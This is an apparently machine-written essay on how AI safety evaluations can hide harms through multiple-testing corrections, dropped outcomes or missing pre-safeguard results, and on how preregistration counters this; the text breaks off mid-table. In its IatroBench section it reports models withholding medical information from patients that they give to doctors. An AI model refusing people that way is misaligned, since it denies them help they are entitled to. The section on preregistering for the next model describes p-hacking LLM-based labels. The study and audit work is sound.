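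Suppose one of twelve behaviours has truly worsened by 2.80 standard errors, a change that an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting. The Bonferroni correction for twelve tests requires a measured change of 2.87 standard errors, which lowers the chance of detection to about 47%. An evaluator could therefore conceal a real harm by applying a respectable correction. For example, if over-refusal rose with a p-value of 0.01, Bonferroni would raise the p-value to 0.12, and the evaluator could truthfully report no significant increase after correction.

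A better approach is to screen for harm without correction, then use new prompts to retest any behaviour that looks worse. The table compares the options, assuming independent outcomes and 500 prompts per version in the first round. A false alarm is a behaviour that appears to have become worse when no behaviour has.

| Approach | Chance of detecting the regression | Chance of any false alarm | Extra answers needed |
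|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 47% | 2.5% | none |
| No correction | 80% | 26% | none |
| No correction, then a repeat with 500 new prompts | 64% | 0.7% | 1,000 per flagged behaviour |
| No correction, then a repeat with 1,000 new prompts | 78% | 0.7% | 2,000 per flagged behaviour |
| Bonferroni with 875 prompts from the start | 80% | 2.5% | about 9,000 |

Repeating the test with 1,000 new prompts detects nearly as many regressions as uncorrected screening and gives far fewer false alarms. It adds little testing, because a harmless intervention triggers an average of only 0.3 repeats. It also protects developers from critics who pick out the worst of twelve results.

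The FDA guidance says that safety outcomes a company plans to test formally raise the same multiplicity issues as any others. It leaves all other safety analyses outside its scope, so it doesn't recommend uncorrected screening. An evaluator who claims that an intervention causes a particular harm should meet the ordinary standard for a claim, and a flag from the first round is only a reason to look again. Showing that the intervention is harmless would take a non-inferiority test, not just an absence of flags.

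### When every outcome has to succeed

No correction is necessary when the evaluator will claim success only if every outcome passes. The FDA calls such outcomes co-primary endpoints. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, and a combination vaccine has to work against each of its target diseases.

Because the trial must show a benefit on both symptoms, the second test makes it harder to claim success. If the drug does nothing for one symptom, the trial can succeed only if the test for that symptom gives a false positive in the drug's favour, which has a 2.5% chance of happening. The chance that the trial succeeds falsely is therefore at most 2.5%, and requiring more outcomes can only lower it.

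Requiring success on every endpoint reduces power. With two independent endpoints and an 80% chance of success on each, the chance of succeeding on both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The FDA suggests designing trials with about 90% power on each endpoint to keep the overall figure at 80%, and advises caution about using more than two. It doesn't let companies compensate by relaxing the significance threshold to 0.06 or 0.07, because the drug must show an effect on every endpoint to be considered effective.

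Many safety claims require success on more than one outcome. An evaluator might require both a significant fall in harmful answers and a non-inferiority result on over-refusal. Requiring all twelve outcomes to pass would be too demanding for most evaluations. With 80% power on each outcome and independent outcomes, an intervention that truly improved all twelve would pass every test only 7% of the time. Raising that 7% to 80% would take about twice as many prompts per outcome. The loss of power is smaller when outcomes rise and fall together.

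A composite score fixed in advance also needs no correction, because it involves only one test. The FDA warns that such a composite can mislead when its parts differ in importance. In a trial of the kidney drug losartan, the composite counted the first of three events to occur, which were a doubling of a blood marker of poor kidney function, kidney failure and death. The blood marker made up 52% of those first events, kidney failure 19% and death 29%. The FDA therefore recommends examining and reporting the results for each component separately. A safety score that combines flattery with instructions for weapons needs the same treatment, because it could improve through less flattery while the weapons results got worse.

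## Detecting selective reporting from outside

Readers can correct for multiplicity only if they know how many outcomes the evaluator measured. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator publishes only her five significant p-values. If a reader applies Holm's procedure to these five, all of them pass. If the reader applies it to all twelve, only the smallest passes. To discover the other seven, the reader needs something besides the paper, such as the study's plan, its code, the developer's earlier reports or a fresh run of the evaluation.

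### Comparing the plan with the report

Outsiders can best detect selective reporting by comparing the published results with a plan written before the study began, because the plan lists the outcomes the researchers meant to measure and identifies the primary one. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues used such plans to check all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, following the same procedure for each.

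1. Find the outcomes planned before the trial started, using the protocol if it was public and otherwise the trial registry, including archived versions of the entry.
2. Search the paper and its appendices for each planned outcome, and record whether it appears and whether a primary outcome has become a secondary one, or the reverse.
3. List every outcome in the paper that wasn't in the plan, and note whether the trialists declared it as new.
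4. Have a second researcher check the coding and a senior colleague repeat it.

The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trialists had declared the change, since there are often good reasons to change an outcome. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%) and sent the journal a correction letter about each of those trials.

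| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
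| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

Thirteen trials left out a planned primary outcome altogether. Across all the trials, the reports left out 367 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. Editors at JAMA and the New England Journal said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, but the new outcomes probably took up about as much space as the missing ones would have.

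The New England Journal also replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The comparison can take up to seven hours, which few readers will spend, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial. Even the journal's editors got a comparison wrong when they disputed one assessment, mistaking a result from the fourth week of treatment for one taken four weeks after treatment ended.

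A discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone picked an outcome for its result, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives. They cite a 2015 review in which eight studies had checked the direction of the changes and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials. Their own coding seems reliable, since they published all of it and know of only two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

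Readers can compare an AI evaluation with its public plan in the same way, if it has one. Because Gringras registered the scaffolding study, readers can see that the paper omits the joint significance test planned in the registration. But few safety evaluations have a public plan, and a vague one would not help much. Almost any honesty test would fit a plan that specifies only that the evaluator will measure honesty. Having several different plans can be as unhelpful as having none, and one of the medical trials had three different lists of outcomes from the same period.

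### Reading the code and the task list

When there is no plan, an outsider can often reconstruct what the evaluator measured. Many benchmarks have a full public list of tasks, so a reader can count the ones missing from a paper or from news coverage of, for example, Gray Swan's tracker. Released code is more informative. Its configuration files usually name every test, model and LLM judge, the results file may have a column for each outcome, and the logs show when each run took place.

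A reader can sometimes detect exclusions or averaging from the published percentages alone. With 500 prompts, every failure rate is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, so a reported rate of 7.3% can't come from one run on all 500. It could come from 36 failures in 493 answers, if the evaluator excluded seven, or from an average over several runs. A reader who has the saved scores can also run a specification curve analysis.

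Code and logs are weaker evidence than a plan because they contain tests that nobody ran, crashed runs, and experiments from before the evaluator settled on a method. Anthropic's 2025 reports used a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR. A reader can see that the benchmark has other tasks, but not whether Anthropic ran them. Evaluators can also tidy their code before releasing it. Readers can use a complete log to detect omitted results, but not switched outcomes, because it doesn't record which outcome the evaluator had planned to base the conclusion on.

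### Following one developer's tests over time

Developers release new models every few months, and each system card can serve as a rough plan for the next. An outsider can make a table with a row for each test and a column for each release, then look for tests that are no longer reported, scores replaced by verbal descriptions, and changes in the threshold or scoring rule.

Two of Anthropic's reports from the first half of 2025 show what comparing reports can uncover. In the earlier report, on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic explained that its test based on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, was saturated. The model scored so well that Anthropic no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out dangerous capabilities. In the later report, on Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that the new models were below the test's threshold and did not mention its earlier judgement. Someone who read only the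 later report would have found the result reassuring.

Between the same two reports, Anthropic replaced a score with a verbal description. In a hacking test on three simulated computer networks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed two. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported only that it generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three.

Changing the number of attempts can alter a result as much as changing the test. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. That increase is plausible, because a model that solves a pass-or-fail task 15% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. DeepMind's explanation is reasonable, since users can also try several times. The change made the model look more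 capable of dangerous work, so developers don't always change a definition in their own favour. Anthropic, by contrast, had planned to allow ten attempts on such tasks and had explained why, but later gave its models one.

Whole tests can also be missing from an evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers on safety, criticized Anthropic for including no human uplift trial (an experiment that measures how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task) in its latest round of risk assessment. This doesn't mean Anthropic hid a bad result. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks of laboratory sessions, so a developer may not repeat such a trial for every release.

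When a dangerous-capability test disappears from a developer's reports, outsiders can't easily tell why, because a very high score gives the developer both a good and a bad reason to drop it. The test may be saturated and no longer able to rule out the capability, or the developer may want to avoid publishing an alarming score. The first explanation is more convincing if the developer described the test's limit before the model reached it and reports a harder test in its place.

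### Running the evaluation again

An independent rerun can reveal that a published figure depends on the set-up. On its subset of RE-Bench, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same tasks. The gap between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore about ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic said its scores are not directly comparable with METR's, which may be true. But reporting a low score on a dangerous-capability test amounts to a claim about safety, and a reader who saw only Anthropic's figures would have thought the model much less capable.

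Reruns are better at correcting an estimate than at proving that someone selected it. The hypothetical evaluator found a 5.6-point reduction in sycophancy, with a standard error of 1.9. If the true reduction is three points, a rerun with 500 new prompts per version will show a reduction 2.6 points smaller on average. But the rerun also has a standard error of about 1.9, so the difference between the two results has a standard error of 2.7. A 2.6-point drop would therefore be unsurprising even if she had chosen sycophancy in advance.

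A rerun reveals more about selective reporting when it includes outcomes that the paper left out. An outsider who tests the model for over-refusal with and without its safeguards may find the harm that the evaluator didn't report. This requires access to both versions, and developers usually release only the one with safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out terms under which developers would give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, along with past results.

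### The p-curve

Researchers in psychology and medicine have also developed statistical tests for selection across a set of published studies. These tests need only the published results.

The p-curve, described by Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons in *P-Curve*, is the distribution of only the significant p-values from a set of studies. If there is no effect and no selection, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with a fifth below 0.01 and a fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. If the effect is real and each study has 80% power, the curve is right-skewed, with about 74% of the p-values below 0.01 and only 3% between 0.04 and 0.05. A left-skewed curve, which rises towards 0.05, suggests that researchers kept trying analyses until one was just significant.

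The simplest version of the test counts how many significant p-values are below 0.025. If the hypothetical evaluator's five p-values had come from five separate studies, all except 0.038 would be below 0.025. If there were no effect, four or more would be that low 19% of the time, so five studies are too few to support a conclusion.

A right-skewed p-curve allows a reader to reject selective reporting as the sole explanation for a set of results, but it doesn't show that the set is complete. Replication Index's *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026) stresses that the p-curve does not test whether publication bias exists. If an intervention works and half the studies of it are missing, the remaining half can still give a right-skewed curve.

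The p-curve also misses the kind of selection that matters most in safety evaluations, which is running several tests and reporting only the smallest p-value. *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* cites an objection by Ulrich and Miller that the original p-curve tests fail to detect this. Suppose evaluators each run twelve independent tests of a useless intervention. The smallest p-value has a 46% chance of being below 0.05 and an 11% chance of being below 0.01. If evaluators report only that p-value, and only when it is below 0.05, about 25% of the reported values will be below 0.01 and only 16% will be between 0.04 and 0.05. The p-curve will therefore be slightly right-skewed, as it would be for a weak but real effect.

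A left-skewed p-curve isn't a reliable sign of p-hacking either. Replication Index's *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) argues that adding participants to a failed study is an inefficient way to reach significance, and that a researcher who wants significant results quickly would do better to abandon the study and start another. This leaves unpublished failures but no cluster of p-values near 0.05. Erdfelder and Heck (2019), in *Detecting Evidential Value and p-Hacking With the p-Curve Tool*, write that left skew can have causes other than p-hacking, and that studies of nonexistent effects sometimes produce right skew.

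### Counting p-values near 0.05

Another test, often called a caliper test, takes all published p-values in a narrow band around 0.05, such as 0.045 to 0.055, and compares the number below 0.05 with the number above. Without selection the two numbers should be almost equal, because the 0.05 threshold is only a convention and a p-value is about as likely to fall just above it as just below. A split as uneven as 40 below and 20 above would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Such a split arises when researchers adjust their analyses until the results pass the threshold, or when results that narrowly fail go unpublished.

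The caliper test needs a very large number of results. If half the interventions that evaluators test work, and each study has 80% power, about 1.7% of all p-values fall in the band around 0.05 that the test examines. Collecting 60 of them would take roughly 3,500 tests. The test also misses selection that happens away from the threshold. An evaluator who publishes near misses as "trends" and drops outcomes with p-values above 0.2 leaves no gap at 0.05. Rounding is another problem, because a p-value reported as "0.05" could fall on either side of the threshold.

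### Too many successes

The excess-significance test compares the number of significant results in a set of studies with the number expected given their sample sizes. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* uses this test. The analyst estimates the true effect, calculates each study's power to detect it, and adds up the powers to get the expected number of significant results.

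Suppose six published evaluations each test the same intervention on 500 prompts per condition, and it truly lowers the failure rate from 12% to 8%. Each evaluation has about a 56% chance of a significant result, so we would expect about 3.4 significant results among the six. The chance that all six are significant is about 3%. If all six report significant results, researchers probably left some failures unpublished or chose some outcomes after seeing the data.

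However, the analyst has to estimate the true effect from the same published studies. If only significant results are published, the average published reduction will be about 5.3 points instead of the true four. At 5.3 points, each study would have 82% power, and six significant results out of six would happen about 31% of the time, so the test would miss the selection. The test can also go wrong when the true effect varies between studies, and even when it works, it can't identify which of the six was selectively reported.

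### Why these tests suit AI evaluations badly

All three tests need p-values or enough detail to calculate them, and AI evaluators seldom publish either. Only about 71 of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Each of those papers would have to report about 50 p-values to reach the 3,500 that the caliper test needs.

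Readers can sometimes calculate a p-value from two failure rates and the number of prompts. But the p-curve and the excess-significance test are best suited to studies that test one claim in similar ways, and safety evaluations differ in behaviour, model, judge and scoring rule. Many also share prompts or models, so their p-values aren't independent. If readers pooled a study of sycophancy in one model with a study of jailbreaks in another, they could learn little about either from the resulting curve.

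The p-curve can't detect faulty judges either. If a judge's errors produced a set of very small p-values, the curve would be strongly right-skewed, and an analyst would read it as good evidence.

AI researchers who don't run significance tests have no reason to seek a p-value below 0.05. They usually want their method to beat its strongest rival, so selective reporting is more likely to produce a cluster of results slightly better than the previous best. Such a cluster is only weak evidence of selective reporting unless we know how often new methods really are slightly better.

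### Results that nobody publishes

None of these tests works on an evaluation that was never published. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported on how often this may happen in China, after reviewing 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). For nine of those releases (1.1% of the total), the result was available at or before launch.

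A disclosure counted only if it gave a specific finding about a named model, for example on harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company had trained or tested its model for safety didn't count. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 releases fit neither group, presumably because their developers made only general statements.

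The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the 857 models were 741 product models and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that released one model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest would therefore score 12.5%, while a company that released and tested only the largest would score 100%. For this reason, SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety.

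The review gives no comparable figure for American developers, so it can't show that Chinese companies disclose less. The leading American companies have published system cards for some of their major models, but the coverage includes no similar count of their smaller releases. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe), but those grades cover much more than disclosure. The review also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is narrower, but it is harder to attribute to the way the review counts releases.

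SemiAnalysis also cautioned that finding no result doesn't prove that a company ran no test. DeepSeek, for example, states in its public documents that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. When a result is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the company never tested the model, tested it and found nothing alarming, or tested it and disliked the answer. Selective reporting is possible only in the last two cases, but a buyer deciding whether to rely on the model is equally uninformed in all three.

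### Half of the evidence

A developer can also publish real results and leave out the ones needed to interpret them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the safety organization FAR.AI, 2025) distinguishes tests run before a developer adds safeguards, which measure what a model could do if the safeguards failed, from tests run afterwards, which measure whether the safeguards work. It examines seven systems from 2024 and early 2025 and finds that most developers reported only one kind or neither. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported results only for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, and Google reported results only with safeguards in place for Gemini 1.5. Meta wrote only that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious users from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1.

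The researchers measured dangerous knowledge and compliance with dangerous requests in four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. To measure compliance, they rewrote the same questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

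| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

A reader who saw only the first column would think GPT-4o and o1 were equally risky. The second column alone would make o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 could give an attacker far more useful information if its safeguards failed. A developer that reports only one column can choose the more flattering one without publishing anything false. These four models are old, and at least one developer, Anthropic, has since published prompt-injection results from before its safeguards were applied.

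Some developers publish their results but not the rule for interpreting them. In its 2025 report on o3, OpenAI described its models as close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Of the four biology tests it reported, OpenAI considered the first nearly saturated, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores put the model below its threshold, or what scores would have put it above. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area and gave results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

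Without a stated rule, a developer can treat whichever tests came out well as the important ones, even if it publishes every score. This has much the same effect as outcome switching. Comparing the report with the code or a rerun won't detect it, because the report omits only the reasoning.

### Reasons to withhold results

Security is the most defensible reason to withhold results. Detailed results showing which steps of pathogen production a model gets right could guide an attacker, and others can copy a published jailbreak within hours. Publishing test questions can ruin a test, because later models may be trained on them. Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold results, because reporting a harder test can make a company look worse than its rivals.

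Security justifies keeping prompts, transcripts and some detailed scores private, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding the fact that a test took place, how many outcomes it had, or whether the model crossed a preset threshold. Bowen and colleagues ask developers to disclose at least whether a model exceeds such thresholds, and to let government AI security institutes test models without safeguards, under strict security. An institute with that access could also check whether the developer had left out an unfavourable result, which readers of a public summary can't do.

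## Fixing outcomes and analyses in advance

Outsiders can compare a report with its plan only if the evaluator published the plan. A preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analyses, which researchers post on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted before they see the data. Analyses fixed in that record are confirmatory, and the rest are exploratory. Since July 2005, leading medical journals have refused to consider unregistered clinical trials.

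### What a plan has to fix

A preregistration for a safety evaluation should be precise enough that a stranger could run the analysis and get the same number. Each item in the table fixes a choice that could otherwise depend on the results.

| Item | What to write down | What the evaluator could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Exact dated identifiers of the models with and without the intervention | Report whichever version did best |
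| Prompts | The full set, or the program that will generate it, with all templates | Drop a template that weakens the result |
| Number of samples | Prompts per version, answers per prompt, temperature | Report a lucky run |
| Judge and rubric | The judge's version, its exact instructions, and a check against human labels | Switch judges after seeing the scores |
| Primary outcome | One behaviour, its scoring rule and the test | Promote the best of twelve results |
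| Family | The tests to correct together, and the procedure | Shrink the family to the tests that passed |
| Margins | The largest acceptable worsening of each side effect | Widen the margin until nothing counts as harm |
| Exclusions | Which answers to drop, and how to treat empty ones | Count empty replies as safe |
| Stopping rule | A fixed total, or the dates of any planned looks | Add prompts after a near miss |

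The hypothetical evaluator with twelve outcomes could have registered a plan like this one:

- Models: the version of 1 October, with and without the intervention, and no other difference between them.
- Prompts: new ones, drawn after registration. Both versions answer each prompt once, at temperature 1.
- Primary outcome: the share of 900 harmful requests that the model helps with. Two-sided paired test at the 0.05 level.
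- Secondary outcomes: sycophancy (900 prompts), deception (900 prompts) and over-refusal (4,000 harmless requests). Test these only if the primary outcome improves significantly, using Holm's correction across the three. For over-refusal, test whether any increase is smaller than 2 percentage points.
- Exploratory outcomes: jailbreaks, prompt injection, reward hacking, power seeking, privacy leaks, social bias, made-up facts and overstated confidence, with 500 prompts each. Report all eight with 95% intervals, and keep them out of the abstract.
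- Judge: one named model with the attached rubric. Two people who don't know which version wrote each answer label 300 random answers per version. If their agreement with the judge falls below a kappa of 0.70 for either version, make no confirmatory claim.
- Exclusions: retry an empty or cut-off reply once. If it fails again, drop that prompt for both versions, report how many were dropped, and repeat the analysis counting those replies as failures.
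- Stopping rule: collect every planned answer before computing any score, and add none afterwards.

The 900 harmful requests give about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 8%. For over-refusal, Holm's procedure may require a p-value below 0.05/3. If the true over-refusal rate is 10% in both versions, 4,000 requests give about an 80% chance of passing at that threshold.

If the p-values came out as before, the evaluator couldn't claim a confirmed reduction in sycophancy under this plan, even with p = 0.003, because harmful compliance would fail its test at p = 0.27. She could still report the reduction as a lead and register sycophancy as the primary outcome of a new study. If the true reduction is three points, that study would need about 1,600 new prompts per version to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

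### Private testing before registration

Trialists register a drug trial before any patient in it has taken the drug, so no results exist yet. But an evaluator can run 500 prompts on a released model in minutes through a private account, without outsiders knowing. Registering an evaluation of a released model therefore proves that the plan is older than the paper, but not that the evaluator hadn't already seen the data.

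Suppose an evaluator privately tests a useless intervention on twelve independent outcomes, registers the best one as primary, and then reports the results she already has. She has a 26% chance of reporting a significant improvement, although readers will think it is 2.5%. If she has to test on prompts drawn after registration, the chance falls to 2.5%, however much private testing she did.

She also has to convince readers that the prompts are new. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a way to do this in a protocol for comparing how efficiently models reason in different languages. The researchers will freeze and timestamp the program that generates their test questions, then take its random seed from a future value of a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at set times. Nobody can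 know the questions when the plan is frozen, and anyone can later check that the researchers used the right seed, though new questions won't correct a faulty judge.

### Preregistering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes that researchers who use a language model to produce or label data commit to using a model that nobody can query yet.

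1. Settle the prompts, settings and analysis using current models.
2. Register all of this, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The eligibility rule must be specific enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families, setting limits on things like price or invalid answers, and saying in advance what to do if a new family appears.

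They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers presumed that none were, because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories, which was the later day in about half the pairs. The researchers ran eleven configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They counted a configuration as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

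Most hacks failed on the next model released. The protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews (74%, 95% interval 54% to 88%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (73%, 58% to 84%). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, was released six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

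These figures are less impressive given how often any configuration crossed the threshold. On the diaries, 44 of the 184 valid results in the paper's table (24%) did so. A configuration picked at random would therefore have failed to cross it on the next model about three times in four, almost the same as the 73% of hacks that the protocol blocked. Many of these hacks may have been noise, since a three-point shift is well within sampling error for 100 items. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for a conventional significance test. On the reviews, 12% of all results crossed the threshold but 26% of hacks carried over, so some configurations did give the same misleading result on successive models.

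The experiment better supports the commitment itself. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration, so a researcher who waited for a newer model and searched again would often have succeeded. The protocol also kept most of its ability to detect real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did.

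The delay is short, since a researcher who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days. But safety evaluators would still run into difficulties, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs results for that model. Results for its successor would come too late and would not answer the developer's question.

A failure on the next model is also ambiguous. If an intervention reduces sycophancy in one model but not in the next, the first result may have come from the configuration, or the newer model may have had little sycophancy to reduce. Some models can't do the task at all. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, gave no usable results on the diaries.

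Access before release is a more serious problem, because the protocol assumes that the next model doesn't exist when the researcher commits to it. Grok 4.20 came out six days after the registration, so xAI almost certainly had a working version already. This doesn't matter for academics without access, but a developer's own staff or outside testers with early access could try every configuration before registering one. Those staff and testers would have to commit to models from companies that give them no early access.

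The protocol works better for LLM judges than for the models under test. An evaluator could save all of the tested model's answers, register the rubric and analysis, and have the first eligible model released afterwards score the answers. She would still be testing the model she cares about, and she couldn't have tuned the rubric to the judge.

### IatroBench and its registered plan

Even researchers who intend to follow their plan usually change some of it during the study. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models withhold medical information that people need. David Gringras, a physician who also wrote the scaffolding study, registered eight hypotheses on OSF before the main data collection and later published a table comparing the registered analyses with the ones he ran.

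The benchmark has 60 scenarios, and 44 of them form pairs in which a patient and a doctor ask about the same problem. In one pair, someone with ten days of a sedative left asks how to reduce the dose safely. Six models each answered every scenario ten times, for 3,600 responses. Two language models scored responses for omission harm, from 0 (the user has a workable way forward) to 4 (the model doesn't engage at all). Gemini 3 Flash scored every response with a short rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 scored some of them with a detailed checklist, and the paper's main results come from Claude's scores.

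| Part of the plan | Registered | Carried out | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Opus scores for every main-run response, no pilot data | 785 Opus scores, 540 of them from a pilot | All eight hypotheses |
| Settings | No system prompt, one temperature for all models | A generic system prompt, GPT-5.2 at its default temperature | All eight, probably only slightly |
| Every model omits important information | Scenario averages, without empty replies | Individual responses, with empty replies scored 4 | Six of six models pass instead of five |
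| Models withhold more from patients than from doctors | A test for each model, with Holm's correction | The same, plus a test of the five-model average | The general claim about models |
| Models omit information for two different reasons | A permutation test | A description of three patterns | The claim has no formal test |
| Check on the Opus scores | Revise the instructions if agreement with physicians is below 0.60 | Not run | The size of each model's gap |

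Changing the unit of analysis affects the result for only one model. When individual responses are analyzed, all six models show significant omission harm (p < 0.0001). The registered analysis, which uses scenario averages and excludes empty replies, gives a p-value of 0.08 for GPT-5.2. This analysis is better because it doesn't count repeated answers to one scenario as separate evidence. Gringras reports both results, but his summary table lists the hypothesis as supported and puts the exception in a note.

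The added aggregate test matters more because the paper's main finding depends on it. Patients received less than doctors by an average of 0.38 points across five models (p = 0.003). The registered tests were significant for only three of the five, Opus, Llama 4 and DeepSeek. The aggregate test is a sensible way to check whether models in general behave this way, but Gringras didn't commit to it in advance. Gemini 3 Flash's scores, which use none of the pilot data, give the finding some support, though they show a smaller gap of 0.22 points (p = 0.0014).

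The most consequential change is that Gringras didn't run the check. Opus's scores put its own gap at 0.65 points, the largest of any model. Gemini 3 Flash's scores put Opus's gap at only 0.06, and with those scores most of the average gap comes from Llama 4, at 0.83. A comparison with physicians' scores could have helped settle which to believe. Two physicians, one of them Gringras, graded 100 responses, but only seven of these also had Opus scores from the main evaluation. On those seven, Opus's scores averaged 1.43 and the physicians' averaged 0.14 and 0.00. Part of this difference comes from the physicians' rubric, which caps the score at 1 if a refusal points the user to help they can reach.

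The claim that Opus knowingly withholds information from patients depends on scores that no physician has properly checked. The sedative example does not depend on those scores, because anyone can read the answers. In the graded responses, Opus gave the doctor a schedule for reducing the dose all five times and never gave the patient one.

The registration was also ambiguous in one place. For scenarios where caution is the right response, it set both a target average of at most 1 for omission harm and a decision rule that the upper confidence limit must not exceed 1.5. The average was 1.15 and the upper limit was 1.37, so the models missed the target but met the rule. Gringras reports the miss but counts the hypothesis as supported. With a single criterion, the registration would have determined in advance whether this result supported the hypothesis.

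Gringras deserves credit for the table and for reporting that his prediction about safety training failed. He expected models with more safety training to show larger gaps, but found almost no correlation (0.10) across only five models. Readers can judge how much each change matters only because he published the plan and listed the departures from it.

### One decision rule for five hypotheses

IatroBench's plan specified tests but not how their results would combine into a general claim. Zhu and Wang's protocol of October 2026 is a good example of how to specify that step, although it has no results yet and studies the cost and accuracy of reasoning in eight languages, not safety.

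1. Each of five hypotheses gets one overall test, which produces one p-value.
2. The five p-values form one family under Holm's correction.
3. A claim about a particular language or model also needs its own simultaneous 95% confidence interval to exclude zero or the registered margin.
4. The researchers may call one approach more efficient only if its accuracy is no more than 2 percentage points worse, at least one cost is lower, and every other cost stays within its margin. Otherwise they may report only the separate effects that qualify.

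A safety evaluator could replace "more efficient" with "safer" and require at least one unsafe behaviour to improve while over-refusal and every other behaviour stay within margins set beforehand.

Zhu and Wang also decide in advance how to handle problems. Timeouts, crashes and unreadable answers count as failures. They may replace a request only once, and only if it failed before reaching the model and for a reason unrelated to the experiment. They won't stop early or collect more data because of an interim result. If their energy measurements prove unreliable, they will drop energy from the tests but keep the family size at five.

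Strict rules require a lot of data. The initial design has 240 questions and 47,520 runs. In a simulation with provisional assumptions, the study needed 2,352 questions, or about 466,000 runs, to reach its target of 90% power. The margins and the number of questions are provisional until the design is frozen, so readers can learn more from the structure of the rule than from its numbers.

### Internal plans, public plans and registered reports

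An evaluator can commit to a plan without publishing it, or have a journal review it. In a registered report, peer reviewers assess the methods before data collection, and the journal provisionally agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. A second review checks whether the researchers followed the plan.

| | Who can verify the date | Who reviews the plan beforehand | Can an unwelcome result disappear? |
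|---|---|---|---|
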